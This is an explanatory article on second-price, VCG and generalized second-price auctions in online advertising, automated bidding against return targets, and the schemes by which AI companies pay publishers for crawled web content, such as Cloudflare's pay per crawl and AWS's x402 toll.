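# Second-price auctions, automated bidding and the pricing of web content for AI systems

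## How advertisements are sold and how AI companies pay for web content

Websites, search engines and apps sell space to advertisers. Software runs most of these sales as auctions, with a separate auction for each space each time a person loads a page. In a newer market, the companies behind AI systems such as ChatGPT pay publishers for the text on their pages. Auctions are rare in this market; large publishers negotiate contracts, and smaller ones can set a price for each page that an AI company's software collects.

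One of the best-known results in auction theory is that, under certain price rules, a buyer does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to that buyer. The market for advertisements and the market for web content used by AI companies differ on most of the conditions this result depends on.

### One advertisement, from page load to payment

When a reader opens a news article with an ad space beside the text, the publisher's ad server has a few dozen milliseconds to find a buyer for that space. The ad server is the program that decides which ad to show, and it relies on exchanges, which are marketplaces that gather offers from advertisers' buying software. Many publishers reach the exchanges through Prebid, a family of free, open-source programs. *Explaining Prebid* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the software requests prices from many exchanges at once and passes the best offers to the ad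 server, which then chooses the ad.

An impression is one showing of one ad to one person. A conversion is whatever the advertiser wants to happen after a click, such as a sale or a sign-up. The advertiser's value for an impression is the most it could pay without losing money on the purchase. Advertisers usually have to estimate this value, since nobody knows in advance who will click. Suppose a shoe shop earns $40 on each sale, one in a thousand viewers clicks on its ad, and one in forty of those who click buys. A click is then worth 0.025 × $40, or $1, and an impression is worth 0.001 × $1, or a tenth of a cent. Because sums that small are awkward, the trade quotes prices for display ads per thousand impressions, a unit known as CPM (cost per mille). The shop's value is $1.00 CPM.

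A bid is the amount an advertiser offers, and an auction is a rule that turns a set of bids into a winner and a payment. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining price*, takes an example from OpenRTB, the technical standard for the messages that pass between sellers and buyers. The publisher sets a floor, the lowest bid it will accept, at $0.85. Bids of $1.00, $0.90 and $0.80 arrive, and the last of them falls below the floor. The $1.00 bidder wins under either of the two common rules, but the price differs:

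- In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, here $1.00.
- In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, here $0.90. The version in the standard's example adds a cent, which makes $0.91.

Advertisers mostly pay per click for search ads, and either per click or per impression for ads inside chatbots. On May 5, 2026, OpenAI added per-click bidding to its ChatGPT advertising, with a recommended opening bid of $3 to $5, alongside its existing rate of $60 per thousand impressions. At those bids, the two options cost the same if between 1.2% and 2% of viewers click, but the advertiser has to guess the click rate.

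The publisher doesn't receive all that the winner pays. Rijo cites a 2018 audit by GroupM, a media-buying company, that put the fees of the buying and selling platforms at roughly 10% each. A 2017 study by the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, put all fees together at close to 40% of advertising spending. A "price" in this market can therefore mean the bid, the amount the winner pays, or the amount the publisher receives.

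### Surplus and honest bids

Surplus is value minus payment. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers, call the same quantity utility and note that economists commonly assume buyers maximize it. (Many advertisers instruct their bidding software to pursue something else, which causes trouble for the theory.)

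Suppose the shoe shop placed the $1.00 bid, which equals its value for a thousand impressions. In the first-price auction it pays the full $1.00, so its surplus is zero. A bid of $0.91 would still have won and left a surplus of $0.09 per thousand impressions. But the shop can't see the rival bid of $0.90, so it has to guess how far below its value it can bid and still win. In the second-price auction the same $1.00 bid wins and the shop pays $0.90. A lower winning bid would not have reduced that price, and a bid under $0.90 would have lost.

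The shop's value is private information because neither the exchange nor the other bidders can see its profit per sale or how well its ads work. Economists call a price rule incentive-compatible, or truthful, if each participant does best by reporting its value honestly, whatever the others report. Under such a rule, the exchange can learn advertisers' values from their bids and give the impression to the one that values it most. For buyers that maximize surplus, the second-price auction is truthful and the first-price auction is not.

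Although second-price auctions are truthful, several large display exchanges switched from them to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2019, according to Rijo. Aggarwal and colleagues date the switch at Google's ad exchange to 2019.

### One web page, from crawl to answer

AI companies collect pages with crawlers, programs that request web pages one after another and save them. Suppose the news site publishes a review of running shoes, and in January a crawler copies it for training. The AI company adds the copy to a very large body of text and adjusts its model's internal numbers to fit all of it. The review then has some influence on the model, but there is no simple way to trace any later answer back to it.

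In June someone asks a chatbot which shoes suit wide feet. The system fetches the review and a few others, draws on them in its answer, and perhaps links to them. Fetching web pages at the time of a question for an AI system to use in its answer is called retrieval. The line between retrieval and earlier collection is a little blurred, because search crawlers also gather pages in advance to build the index that a system consults when a question arrives.

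When an AI system retrieves web pages to answer a question, it leaves a record of the question, the time and the pages, and a payment can be based on any of these. With training, there is little to charge for except the copying itself.

AI bots nonetheless collect web content mostly for training. Search Engine Journal's *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* cites data from Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, that attributes nearly 80% of AI bot activity to training. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reports that training crawlers produced nearly five times the traffic of search crawlers in June 2026. It adds that search crawlers might lead people to click through to the publisher, whereas training crawlers offer no comparable return.

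Cloudflare's default settings treat training crawlers and search crawlers differently. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reported in July that, from September 15, Cloudflare would block training crawlers on pages with ads unless the site's owner chose to allow them. FutureCIO (2026) reported that new customers' sites would still admit search crawlers by default, and that the same settings would apply to existing free customers who made no choice.

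### Four payment models

On November 2, 2026, Prebid.org, which maintains the Prebid software, published a guide to how AI companies pay publishers. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the four models in the guide.

| Model | Who pays | What triggers the charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay per access | The AI company that runs the crawler | Each page the crawler fetches |
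| Pay per use | The buyer of a permitted use | Each use of the content, such as summarizing or displaying a page |
| Revenue share | The company behind an AI product | The product's own revenue, part of which the company divides by its own measure of each publisher's contribution |
| Direct deal | The AI company, with no intermediary | The terms of a negotiated contract |

AI companies pay the large sums through direct deals with publishers. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That averages about $50 million a year, the top of the range that Rijo gives for such contracts. These contracts go mostly to the largest publishers. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI platforms in the year before its July 2026 product launch, according to IT Brief New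 Zealand.

Under pay per access, AI companies pay for each page they fetch. Cloudflare's minimum price is $0.001 per page, so a million paid fetches at that price bring in $1,000, before a commission that Cloudflare does not disclose. A publisher would need 50 billion such fetches a year to match $50 million. PPC Land reported that the IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, had used the same price as an example in a June 2025 framework. The price works out to $1 per thousand pages, which equals the winning bid in the OpenRTB example and is a sixtieth of OpenAI's CPM rate for ads in ChatGPT. The comparison with ad prices is loose because one fetched page may be used in one answer or many.

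Pay per use is meant to tie payment to how AI companies use content rather than how often they crawl it. In *Making AI search smarter*, Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement, Conroy calls crawling a crude measure of value. An AI company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is testing two alternatives. If publishers opt in, the search company Ceramic.ai pays them when their content appears in its results. In the test with You.com, another search company, software agents pay on demand for individual pieces of premium content. Conroy describes the effort as an experiment and gives no rates.

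Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in September, in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, that Google has its own scheme for paying publishers. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, found that one early participant received more than $1 million a year, while small and midsize sites got less than 0.1% of what they earn from advertising.

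### One paid request

Pay per access is the easiest model to follow in detail because Cloudflare has documented every message. A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. Code 402, "Payment Required", dates from 1997 but was almost unused until Cloudflare adopted it for pay per access, as described in *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025).

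The publisher sets a price for its site and chooses whether to allow, charge or block each crawler. The crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare, sets up billing, and has the crawler sign its requests cryptographically so that nobody else can run up charges in its name. A purchase takes two requests. In the example in Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, the crawler requests a page and gets a 402 response with the line "crawler-price: USD 0.01". If the operator has configured it to accept, the crawler repeats the request with a line agreeing to that exact price. The second response has code 200 and contains the page and a line confirming a charge of one cent.

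The crawler can also do this in one step by including a maximum price in its first request. If the publisher's price is at or below that maximum, the crawler gets the page and its operator owes the publisher's price, not the maximum. If the price is higher, the crawler gets a 402 response and no page.

Cloudflare is the merchant of record, meaning the legal seller that handles the money. It adds up the recorded charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the publisher. Cloudflare's current documentation, *AI Crawl Control*, specifies monthly payouts through the payment company Stripe. Publishers can now vary the price by page, though Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ* says they can't vary it by crawler.

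How much crawler operators pay this way is unclear. The product was still in closed beta in November 2026, and Cloudflare has not named any operator that pays. A publisher can set "charge" for a crawler whose operator has no billing account, but this has the same effect as blocking it, except that the crawler also receives a notice that the page has a price.

Because the unit of sale is the fetch, an operator pays again each time it fetches the same page, even if the page hasn't changed. By Conroy's figures, more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to unchanged pages. An operator that stores its copy pays once, however many answers it draws from it. The bill therefore depends much more on how the operator manages its storage than on what the page contributes to answers.

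Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud-computing company, added a similar toll to its web firewall on June 15, 2026. The firewall returns a 402 response with prices in the format of x402, an open protocol for payments between machines (AWS, 2026). According to AWS's *AI traffic monetization*, the client then sends a signed payment authorization on one of the accepted payment networks, and the firewall verifies it and fetches the content. Search Engine Journal reports that clients pay through the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency.

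The main difference from Cloudflare's design is that the bot sends authorization to pay with its request, whereas Cloudflare adds up the charges and bills for them later. The x402 protocol does not require the paying agent to have an account, so it could in principle work with anonymous bots too. AWS also lets owners vary the charge by section of the site, category of bot or how firmly the bot has proved its identity, according to *AWS WAF lets publishers charge AI bots for content* (Bacudo, 2026). At launch the feature worked only for sites on CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network.

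### Who pays whom

An advertiser pays to have its material shown to readers, whereas a publisher is paid when an AI company uses its material in an answer. The private information is also held by different parties. An advertiser knows what an appearance is worth to it, and the auction is designed to reveal that value. In the content market, the AI company is the buyer and is best placed to judge how much a page adds to its answers. The publisher privately knows the lowest price it would accept.

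The reversal isn't complete, because many publishers also want to appear in AI answers. Search Engine Journal argues that charging a crawler is mainly a decision about visibility, since a shop that wants chatbots to recommend it may lose more by turning a crawler away than it could collect in fees. No public study has measured that loss. News publishers seem to get little traffic in return for their content. Conroy cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary in Google's results clicked a link inside it 1% of the time. But a site that gained enough from being cited would be willing to let crawlers in for free, or even to become an advertiser by paying for a place in the answer.

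The second-price result assumes that buyers know their own values, maximize surplus and compete for something only one of them can have, and that the seller applies the announced rule. Advertising meets these conditions imperfectly, and less well since software took over the bidding. In the content market, an AI company that pays one cent for a shoe review doesn't outbid anyone, since its rivals can buy the same review a second later. Which of the conditions for truthful pricing does the market for web content meet?

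## When bidding one's true value is the best strategy

The proof that honest bids are best in a second-price auction shows the conditions for truthful pricing. This short proof uses "truthful" in a stricter sense than the everyday one.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea of incentive compatibility in 1972, according to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a public explainer on the prize that Hurwicz shared. In an auction for one item, a bidder with value v that wins at price p has a surplus of v − p, and a bidder that loses and pays nothing has a surplus of zero. The auction is incentive-compatible if, for every bidder, every value v, every alternative bid b and every combination of rival bids,

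surplus from bidding v ≥ surplus from bidding b.

*Mechanism Design Basics* (Goldner, 2023) defines a dominant strategy as a bid that is guaranteed to maximize a bidder's utility no matter what the others do. Other bids may do equally well, but none can do better. When honest bidding meets this definition, it is a best choice even if rivals bid dishonestly or foolishly.

Much of auction theory uses a weaker sense of truthfulness, truthfulness on average, which means that honest bidding gives a bidder the highest expected surplus as long as the others bid honestly too. A bidder that relies on this has to trust its rivals to bid honestly and know roughly how their values are distributed.

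### The proof for one item

Suppose three advertisers compete for one ad space, which is worth $10 to A, $7 to B and $4 to C. If all three bid their true values in a second-price auction, A wins, pays B's bid of $7 and has a surplus of $3. B and C have a surplus of zero.

Overbidding can't help any of them. A wins and pays $7 whether it bids $10 or $12. B still loses the auction if it bids $9, and if it bids $11, it wins but pays A's bid of $10 for something worth $7 to it, a loss of $3. C would lose $6 if it outbid A.

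Underbidding doesn't help either. If A bids $8, it still wins and pays $7, but if it bids $6, it loses the ad space to B and gives up its $3 surplus. B and C would lose even if they bid their true values, so bidding less doesn't change their outcome.

The general argument replaces these numbers with m, the highest rival bid. A bidder that bids more than m wins and pays m. It is as if the bidder faced a fixed price that it can't see or influence. It should buy if m is below v and decline if m is above v, and a bid of v does both. A bid b above v changes the result only if m lies between v and b, in which case the bidder pays more than the item is worth to it. A bid b below v changes the result only if m lies between b and v, in which case the bidder misses a surplus of v − m. If m equals v, the surplus is zero whether the bidder wins or loses.

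The economist William Vickrey made this argument in his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, on the condition that the bidders don't collude. The proof takes the rival bids as given, so it doesn't cover bidders who coordinate their bids. For example, if A paid B $1 to bid $4 instead of $7, A's price would drop by $3 and B would be $1 better off.

Vickrey also worked out the best bid in a first-price auction. If N similar bidders have values spread evenly between zero and some maximum, each should bid (N − 1)/N of its value, or two-thirds with three bidders. This is best only if the rivals follow the same formula and the bidder is right about how their values are spread. When bidders differ or make mistakes, the item can go to someone other than the bidder who values it most.

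In the symmetrical case, the seller earns the same on average under both rules, because lower bids in the first-price auction exactly offset the winner paying the highest bid instead of the second-highest. Vickrey therefore favored the second-price auction mostly because it avoids wasted effort, since each bidder only has to work out what the item is worth to it, without researching the other bidders.

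### The only price that works

A bidder can have a reason to misstate its value even when its own bid doesn't set the price it pays. Vickrey showed this by considering a sale at the third-highest bid. If A, B and C bid their true values under that rule, A wins and pays $4. But B could bid $11, win, pay the same $4 and gain $3. B gains by overbidding because the price is lower than the bid it has to beat.

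Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, found the general condition for auctions in which each bidder has one private number, such as its value for the item. The condition has two parts:

- A bidder's chance of winning must not fall as its bid rises. If the good comes in quantities, as clicks do, the same applies to the quantity it receives.
- Once the seller has settled who wins at each combination of bids, the payments follow, apart from a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the bidder's own bid.

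Myerson proved this for truthfulness on average. Brown University's *Myerson’s Payment Characterization* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the proof for the stricter sense used here. Hold the rival bids fixed, and let x(v) be the quantity a bidder receives if it reports v and p(v) the amount it pays. Now take two possible values, v and a lower one, t. A bidder whose value is v must not gain by reporting t, and a bidder whose value is t must not gain by reporting v. Written out and combined, these two requirements give

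v × [x(v) − x(t)] ≥ p(v) − p(t) ≥ t × [x(v) − x(t)].

Since v is larger than t, both inequalities can hold only if x(v) is at least x(t), which is the first part of the condition. The middle term is the extra payment for reporting v instead of t, and it has to lie between t and v for each extra unit. As t moves closer to v, the gap closes. Each extra unit must therefore cost exactly the bid at which the bidder begins to receive it. If a bidder with a value of zero receives and pays nothing, the total is

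p(v) = v × x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

For A, x is zero at bids below $7 and one at bids above $7, so the integral of x from 0 to 10 is 3 and A pays $10 − $3 = $7. If the highest bidder always wins and losers pay nothing, charging the winner the second-highest bid is the only payment rule that makes bidding one's true value the best strategy.

Bidding one's true value is still the best strategy when there is a price floor, provided the seller sets the floor without looking at the bids. With a floor of $8, A has to bid at least $8 instead of $7 to win, and pays $8. With a floor of $11, nobody wins. Floors matter because of another of Myerson's results, the revenue-equivalence theorem. Under Myerson's assumptions, which include independent values and bidders that are indifferent to risk, a seller's expected revenue depends only on who wins in each case and how much surplus the lowest-value bidders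 get. This explains the equal averages that Vickrey found, and means a seller who wants more money has to change who wins. Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction sometimes doesn't sell to the highest bidder.

### Vickrey, Clarke and Groves

A search results page has several ad slots, and a higher slot is worth more than a lower one. The second-price rule for one item doesn't set a price for each slot, but the VCG mechanism does. It is named after Vickrey and two later economists, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published their versions in 1971 and 1973.

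The operator collects everyone's reported values and chooses the allocation with the highest total. Each participant then pays the loss its presence causes the others, which is the total value the others would have had without it minus the total they have with it. In the example with one ad space, B would have won without A and had a value of $7. With A present, B and C get nothing, so A pays $7. B and C pay nothing because their presence doesn't change anyone else's result.

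Varian (2005) explains in *Position Auctions* why bidding one's true value is the best strategy under this rule. A participant's surplus is its own value for the chosen allocation plus the others' reported values for it, minus the total reported value the others could have had without the participant. The participant can't affect the last amount. The first two add up to the total that the operator maximizes, if the participant's own report is true. An honest participant therefore gets the allocation it would have chosen for itself under these payments, and a false report can't lead the operator to a better one.

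Varian and Harris (2014) point out in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that VCG gives advertisers a reason to report their true values but does not necessarily do the same for publishers, and that in general no mechanism does so for both. The Nobel explainer gives the example of a woman who may sell her piano to one possible buyer. Each knows only what the piano is worth to them. Suppose both name a price and, if his is higher, they trade halfway between the two. She gains by asking for more than her true value, and he gains by offering less than his. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then even in the best outcome they trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least 1/4, so some sales that would benefit both of them don't happen.

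When buyers and sellers both have private information about what a good is worth to them, no voluntary scheme can ensure that they make every worthwhile trade unless someone outside the trade pays for it. Vickrey found this cost in 1961, when he considered a public agency that would buy from producers and sell to consumers on terms that made both sides honest. The agency would have to pay out more than it took in. The problem is relevant to web content, where both sides have private information.

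### Two slots on a search page

Search engines built their business on a rule that resembles VCG but is not truthful. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, report that more than 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005 came from auctions of this kind. In the generalized second-price auction, or GSP, each advertiser submits one bid per click. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next highest gets the second slot, and so on down the page. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser just below it. (Google also adjusted bids for the quality of the ad, which the example leaves out.)

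With only one slot, GSP is an ordinary second-price auction. Edelman and colleagues showed with a small example that this is no longer true with two slots, although Google's marketing material referred to Vickrey and to Nobel Prize-winning economic theory. In the example, the top slot brings 200 clicks an hour and the second brings 199. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and the last two bid those values. The table shows what the first advertiser gets by bidding $10 or $3 under GSP and, for comparison, under VCG.

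| Rule | First advertiser's bid | Clicks per hour | Payment per hour | Surplus per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSP | $10 (honest) | 200 | $800 | $1,200 |
| GSP | $3 | 199 | $398 | $1,592 |
| VCG | $10 (honest) | 200 | $402 | $1,598 |
| VCG | $3 | 199 | $398 | $1,592 |

Under GSP, the advertiser gains $392 an hour by bidding $3, because it gives up one click and pays $2 instead of $4 for each of the other 199.

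Under VCG, the $10 advertiser pays for the harm it does to the other two. The $4 advertiser misses the top slot and loses one click, worth $4. The $2 advertiser is pushed off the page and loses 199 clicks worth $2 each, or $398. The total payment is $402. Myerson's formula gives the same amount, since the first 199 clicks become available at a bid of $2 and the last one at a bid of $4. Moving up from the second slot therefore costs $4 and brings in a click worth $10, so bidding its true value earns the advertiser $6 more than bidding $3.

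Under GSP, bidding below one's true value isn't always more profitable. In another of the paper's examples, the second slot brings only 100 clicks and everything else is the same. The first advertiser then earns $1,200 by bidding its true value and taking the top slot, against $800 in the second. But an auction rule is truthful only if bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others bid. Under GSP, an advertiser needs to know its rivals' bids and the click rates to tell whether it should bid its true value.

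### Why search engines used an untruthful rule

GSP replaced a worse design, the first-price auction, which the company later called Overture began using in 1997 to sell search ads by the click. Advertisers could change their bids at any time. Edelman and colleagues describe what happens with the same three values and two slots that get 200 and 100 clicks. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to stay ahead of the $2 advertiser. The $10 advertiser bids $2.02 for the top slot, the $4 advertiser answers with $2.03, and the two keep outbidding each other. At a little over $3, the $4 advertiser would do better to drop back to $2.01. Its rival can then drop to $2.02, and the bids start rising again. Advertisers therefore had a reason to buy software that could revise bids faster than their competitors' software.

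Google introduced GSP in February 2002, and Overture later switched to it. An advertiser never wants to pay more than a cent above the next bid below its own. GSP charges that price automatically, so advertisers gain less from constantly adjusting their bids. But the case against first-price search auctions is weaker than it once seemed. *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* (Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz, 2024) showed that bids can settle down if the search engine ranks ads by the bid times a quality score that varies randomly. Revenue can then be substantially higher than under GSP.

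According to Varian and Harris, GSP's main architect, the engineer Eric Veach, devised a truthful auction a few months after GSP launched, and Varian recognized it as VCG. Google considered switching to it in the summer of 2002 but shelved the idea for three reasons. GSP was growing so fast that it took up much of the engineers' attention, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to raise the bids they were used to.

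The last of these was a financial risk. In the example with 200 and 199 clicks, honest bids bring the search engine $1,198 an hour under GSP and $800 under VCG. Edelman and colleagues prove that, for the same bids, every advertiser pays at least as much under GSP as under VCG. If advertisers had learned to bid low under GSP and were slow to raise their bids after a switch to VCG, revenue would have fallen.

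GSP also has a more theoretical defense, based on its equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of bids in which no advertiser can gain by changing only its own bid. GSP can have many, so Edelman and colleagues focus on those in which no advertiser would rather have the slot above its own at the price that slot's occupant pays. Varian independently studied the same equilibria. In all of them, advertisers with higher values get higher slots, as they would under VCG. The search engine earns at least as much as it would from honest bids under VCG, and it earns the same amount in the equilibrium that is cheapest for advertisers.

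With slots of 200 and 199 clicks, the cheapest equilibrium has the $2 advertiser bidding $2 and the $4 advertiser bidding $2.01. The $10 advertiser can bid anything higher and pays 200 × $2.01, or $402, which is the VCG price. The $4 advertiser has no reason to move because it would earn $398 in either the second slot or the top slot at $2.01 a click. If the $2 advertiser bids its value, the $4 advertiser can bid up to $2.04 before the $10 advertiser would prefer the second slot. The ads end up in the right order at close to VCG prices, although the $4 advertiser bids only about half its value.

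This analysis assumes that advertisers have learned one another's values. To explain how they might reach such an outcome without that knowledge, Edelman and colleagues model an auction in which a clock shows a rising price and advertisers drop out one by one. Each advertiser knows its own value and the probability distribution of the others' values, and sees the prices at which rivals drop out. Under some technical restrictions, the model has a single equilibrium, which gives everyone the same surplus as VCG. In the example, the $2 advertiser drops out at $2 and the $4 advertiser at $2.01. Real search auctions have no such clock, and the model is meant only to approximate how bids adjust over time.

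Varian tested the theory on a random sample of 2,425 Google auctions from one day, each with at least five ads. In equilibrium, the cost of each extra click should rise as an advertiser moves up the page. The observed prices often followed this pattern. Where they didn't, Varian calculated the smallest changes to the ads' quality scores that would make the prices fit, and these averaged 5.8%. This is fairly good evidence that advertisers were responding sensibly to prices, but weaker evidence that the slots went to the advertisers that valued them most, because Varian had to infer those values from the same prices. Both papers assume that a click is worth the same to an advertiser in every slot.

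Even if GSP reaches a good outcome, its bids are hard to use for anything else. An advertiser's best bid changes with the layout of the page, and by 2012 Google wanted to vary the layout of its contextual ads, which it matches to the text of a web page. For example, showing one enlarged, very relevant ad could bring more clicks than showing four. These ads also competed on exchanges that ran ordinary second-price auctions, where a bid lowered to suit GSP would be too low. Google moved contextual ads to a version of VCG in late 2012. Varian and Harris describe this version as reasonably close to the pure form, and say that Facebook also used VCG.

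### What the proof assumes

The proof for the second-price auction rests on six premises, and each supports a particular step.

1. The bidder knows its value. This is what allows it to place its bid exactly at the point where a purchase stops being worthwhile. Aggarwal and colleagues note that advertisers can find it difficult to express their values in money. An estimate is good enough if nothing the rivals know would change it. But Myerson gives the example of a painting that may be an old master or a copy. There, a rival's low bid may be a sign that the painting is a copy, and a bidder that wins with its first estimate may have paid too much.

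2. The bidder maximizes surplus. The proof counts any purchase above v as a loss and any missed purchase below v as a lost gain. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World*, point out that bidding software with a return target treats payment only as a limit, so the classic results don't directly apply to it.

3. Rounds are independent. The proof assumes that a bid affects only the current sale. Vickrey considered two identical items sold one after the other to bidders who each want one. With three similar bidders whose values are spread evenly from zero, each should bid only half its value for the first item, since losing it leaves a chance to buy the second more cheaply.

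4. The good is scarce. The price m exists because a rival wants the same item and only one of them can have it. Under VCG, a participant that takes nothing away from the others pays nothing.

5. Non-payers are excluded. Underbidding is a mistake only because the loser goes without. If A could use the ad space even after losing the auction, it would get the full $10 of value for free and should bid zero.

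6. The operator follows the rule. The proof treats m as a real bid that doesn't depend on the winner's. If the seller could see A's bid of $10 and invent a rival bid of $9.99, A would in effect be in a first-price auction and should bid less than its value. Vickrey foresaw the problem and suggested that a trustworthy third party collect and certify all the bids before the seller sees any of them.

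## Automated bidding against a return target

The proof that honest bids are best assumes a bidder that judges each purchase by its surplus. Many advertisers no longer judge purchases one by one. They give an auto-bidder a goal and limits for a whole campaign, and this software turns them into a bid in each auction.

### What advertisers hand over

The oldest kind of instruction is a budget. The advertiser sets a daily amount, and the auto-bidder tries to get as many clicks as possible for it. A newer kind is a target cost per sale, called target CPA (cost per acquisition). The shoe shop that earns $40 on each sale might ask for as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $20.

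Since each sale is worth $40, the shop is asking for at least $2 of value for every $1 it spends. A return target, written τ here, is the minimum required ratio of total value to total spending, averaged over many purchases. The shop's target is τ = 2, or 200% in the industry's notation. Advertisers whose sales differ in value can set the ratio directly, as a target ROAS (return on ad spend). In either case, the auto-bidder uses machine-learning predictions of how likely each viewer is to click and buy.

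Google also offers strategies that aim to maximize conversions or conversion value without a target. In June 2026, it announced that it would again list these separately from the strategies with targets (Google, 2026).

Google's *Nespresso boosts direct-to-consumer revenue by leveraging AI-powered Search campaigns*, an undated promotional page, states that more than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding. Visionary Marketing (2026), a British agency, reports that Google's Smart Bidding strategies handle 84% of spending on Google Ads, up from 47% in 2022, and that advertisers set bids by hand for only 3%. The agency seems to have counted only campaigns it manages, so these figures may not hold for the whole market. Coussons (2026), in *AI in Google Ads*, cites a June 2025 study of 24,702 campaigns by the software company Optmyzr, in which 51% of advertisers put more than half their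 budget into Performance Max, a type of campaign that runs only on automated bids. None of these figures shows how much of the spending has a return target.

### The bid formula

A surplus maximizer, the buyer of classical auction theory, maximizes value minus payment. An auto-bidder with a return target is usually modeled as a value maximizer, which maximizes total value and counts payment only through a budget or a return target. Let vⱼ be the value of impression j and pⱼ its price, and let xⱼ be 1 if the auto-bidder wins it and 0 if not. Leaving budgets aside, the problem is to

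maximize Σ vⱼxⱼ subject to Σ vⱼxⱼ ≥ τ × Σ pⱼxⱼ.

The solution uses a shadow price, α, which is the extra value the auto-bidder could collect if the constraint were one unit looser. Winning an impression with value v and price p adds v to the total. It also changes the slack in the constraint by v − τp, and each unit of slack is worth α. The impression is therefore worth buying if

v + α(v − τp) ≥ 0, or equivalently p ≤ v(1 + α)/(ατ).

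In a second-price auction, the price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid. The auto-bidder can simply bid v(1 + α)/(ατ), and it will win the impressions that pass this test and lose the rest. Since α and τ are the same for every impression, the auto-bidder needs only one number, the bid multiplier (1 + α)/(ατ), by which it scales all its values. (Aggarwal and colleagues write the bid as (1/α + τ)v, but in that formula their τ is the most the advertiser will spend per unit of value, the inverse of the τ used here.)

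A hypothetical example with τ = 1 shows the difference between the two kinds of buyer. Three impressions are sold in second-price auctions, each priced at the highest rival bid.

| Impression | Value | Price | Value per dollar | Bid with multiplier 1 | Bid with multiplier 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $10 | $4 | 2.50 | $10 | $15 |
| Second | $6 | $7 | 0.86 | $6 | $9 |
| Third | $3 | $9 | 0.33 | $3 | $4.50 |

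A surplus maximizer bids its values, buys only the first impression and has a surplus of $6. A value maximizer with a multiplier of 1.5 also buys the second impression, paying $7 for something worth $6. It still meets the target because it gets $16 of value for $11 in total, but the $1 loss on the second impression reduces its surplus to $5. Buying all three would miss the target, since they are worth $19 and cost $20.

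The second-price auction is still truthful for surplus maximizers, but a value maximizer does better by bidding above its values. According to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), a multiplier of 1 always gives the highest surplus but usually not the most value under a return target.

The first two purchases leave $5 of slack. If each row stands for a recurring kind of impression, the auto-bidder can use this slack to buy some of the third kind. Each one costs $6 more than it is worth, so the auto-bidder can afford five out of every six. An extra dollar of slack would buy a sixth of an impression worth $3, which adds $0.50 of value, so α is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1.5/0.5, or 3. The auto-bidder therefore bids exactly $9 for the third kind.

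One multiplier is enough in a second-price auction because the auto-bidder should buy the impressions with the most value per dollar first, and bidding the same multiple of its value on every impression does this. It isn't enough in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. The auto-bidder then saves money by bidding just above the strongest rival on each impression, and the rivals' bids needn't be proportional to its own values.

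### How the auto-bidder finds the multiplier

The right α depends on values and prices in future auctions, so the auto-bidder has to adjust α as it goes. A simple rule is to start with a guess and subtract η(v − τp) after each purchase, where η is a small step size. A bargain lowers α and raises later bids, and an expensive purchase does the opposite. If the auto-bidder loses an auction, α stays the same.

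In the constructed example, suppose the same three impressions come up in every round, α starts at 1, η is 0.05 and a tied bid loses. After the first purchase, α falls by 0.05 × $6 to 0.7, and the multiplier rises from 2 to about 2.4. The second purchase raises α to 0.75. The auto-bidder then bids $7 for the third impression and loses. In round two, it bids $9 for that impression, ties and loses again. From round three on, it settles into a cycle, winning the third impression in five rounds out of six, which is the best it could have done with full knowledge.

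Aggarwal and colleagues describe several algorithms of this type and measure them by regret, the gap between the value an algorithm collects and the most it could have collected knowing everything in advance. If values and prices in each auction come from the same unknown distribution, the regret of a 2023 algorithm by Feng and co-authors grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. With a hundred times as many auctions, the gap is about ten times as large, so the loss per auction shrinks. The basic version can miss the return target slightly, but a refined version meets it strictly. If values and prices can change in arbitrary ways, no algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the best result.

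Prices also depend on what rival auto-bidders are learning. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which two auto-bidders could settle into either of two stable states, depending on where they started, and three auto-bidders could cycle forever.

In October 2026, Tal Akabas, a product manager at Google Ads, denied advertisers' long-held belief that a new target makes the bidding software start learning again from scratch. On steady campaigns, Akabas said, bids scale in proportion to the new target (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*). The bid formula supports this as a first approximation, because halving the allowed cost per sale doubles τ, which halves the bid if α stays the same. But α usually changes too. In the example with recurring impressions, raising τ from 1 to 2 raises α from 0.5 to 0.75, and the best multiplier drops from 3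 to about 1.17, rather than to the 1.5 that proportional scaling would give.

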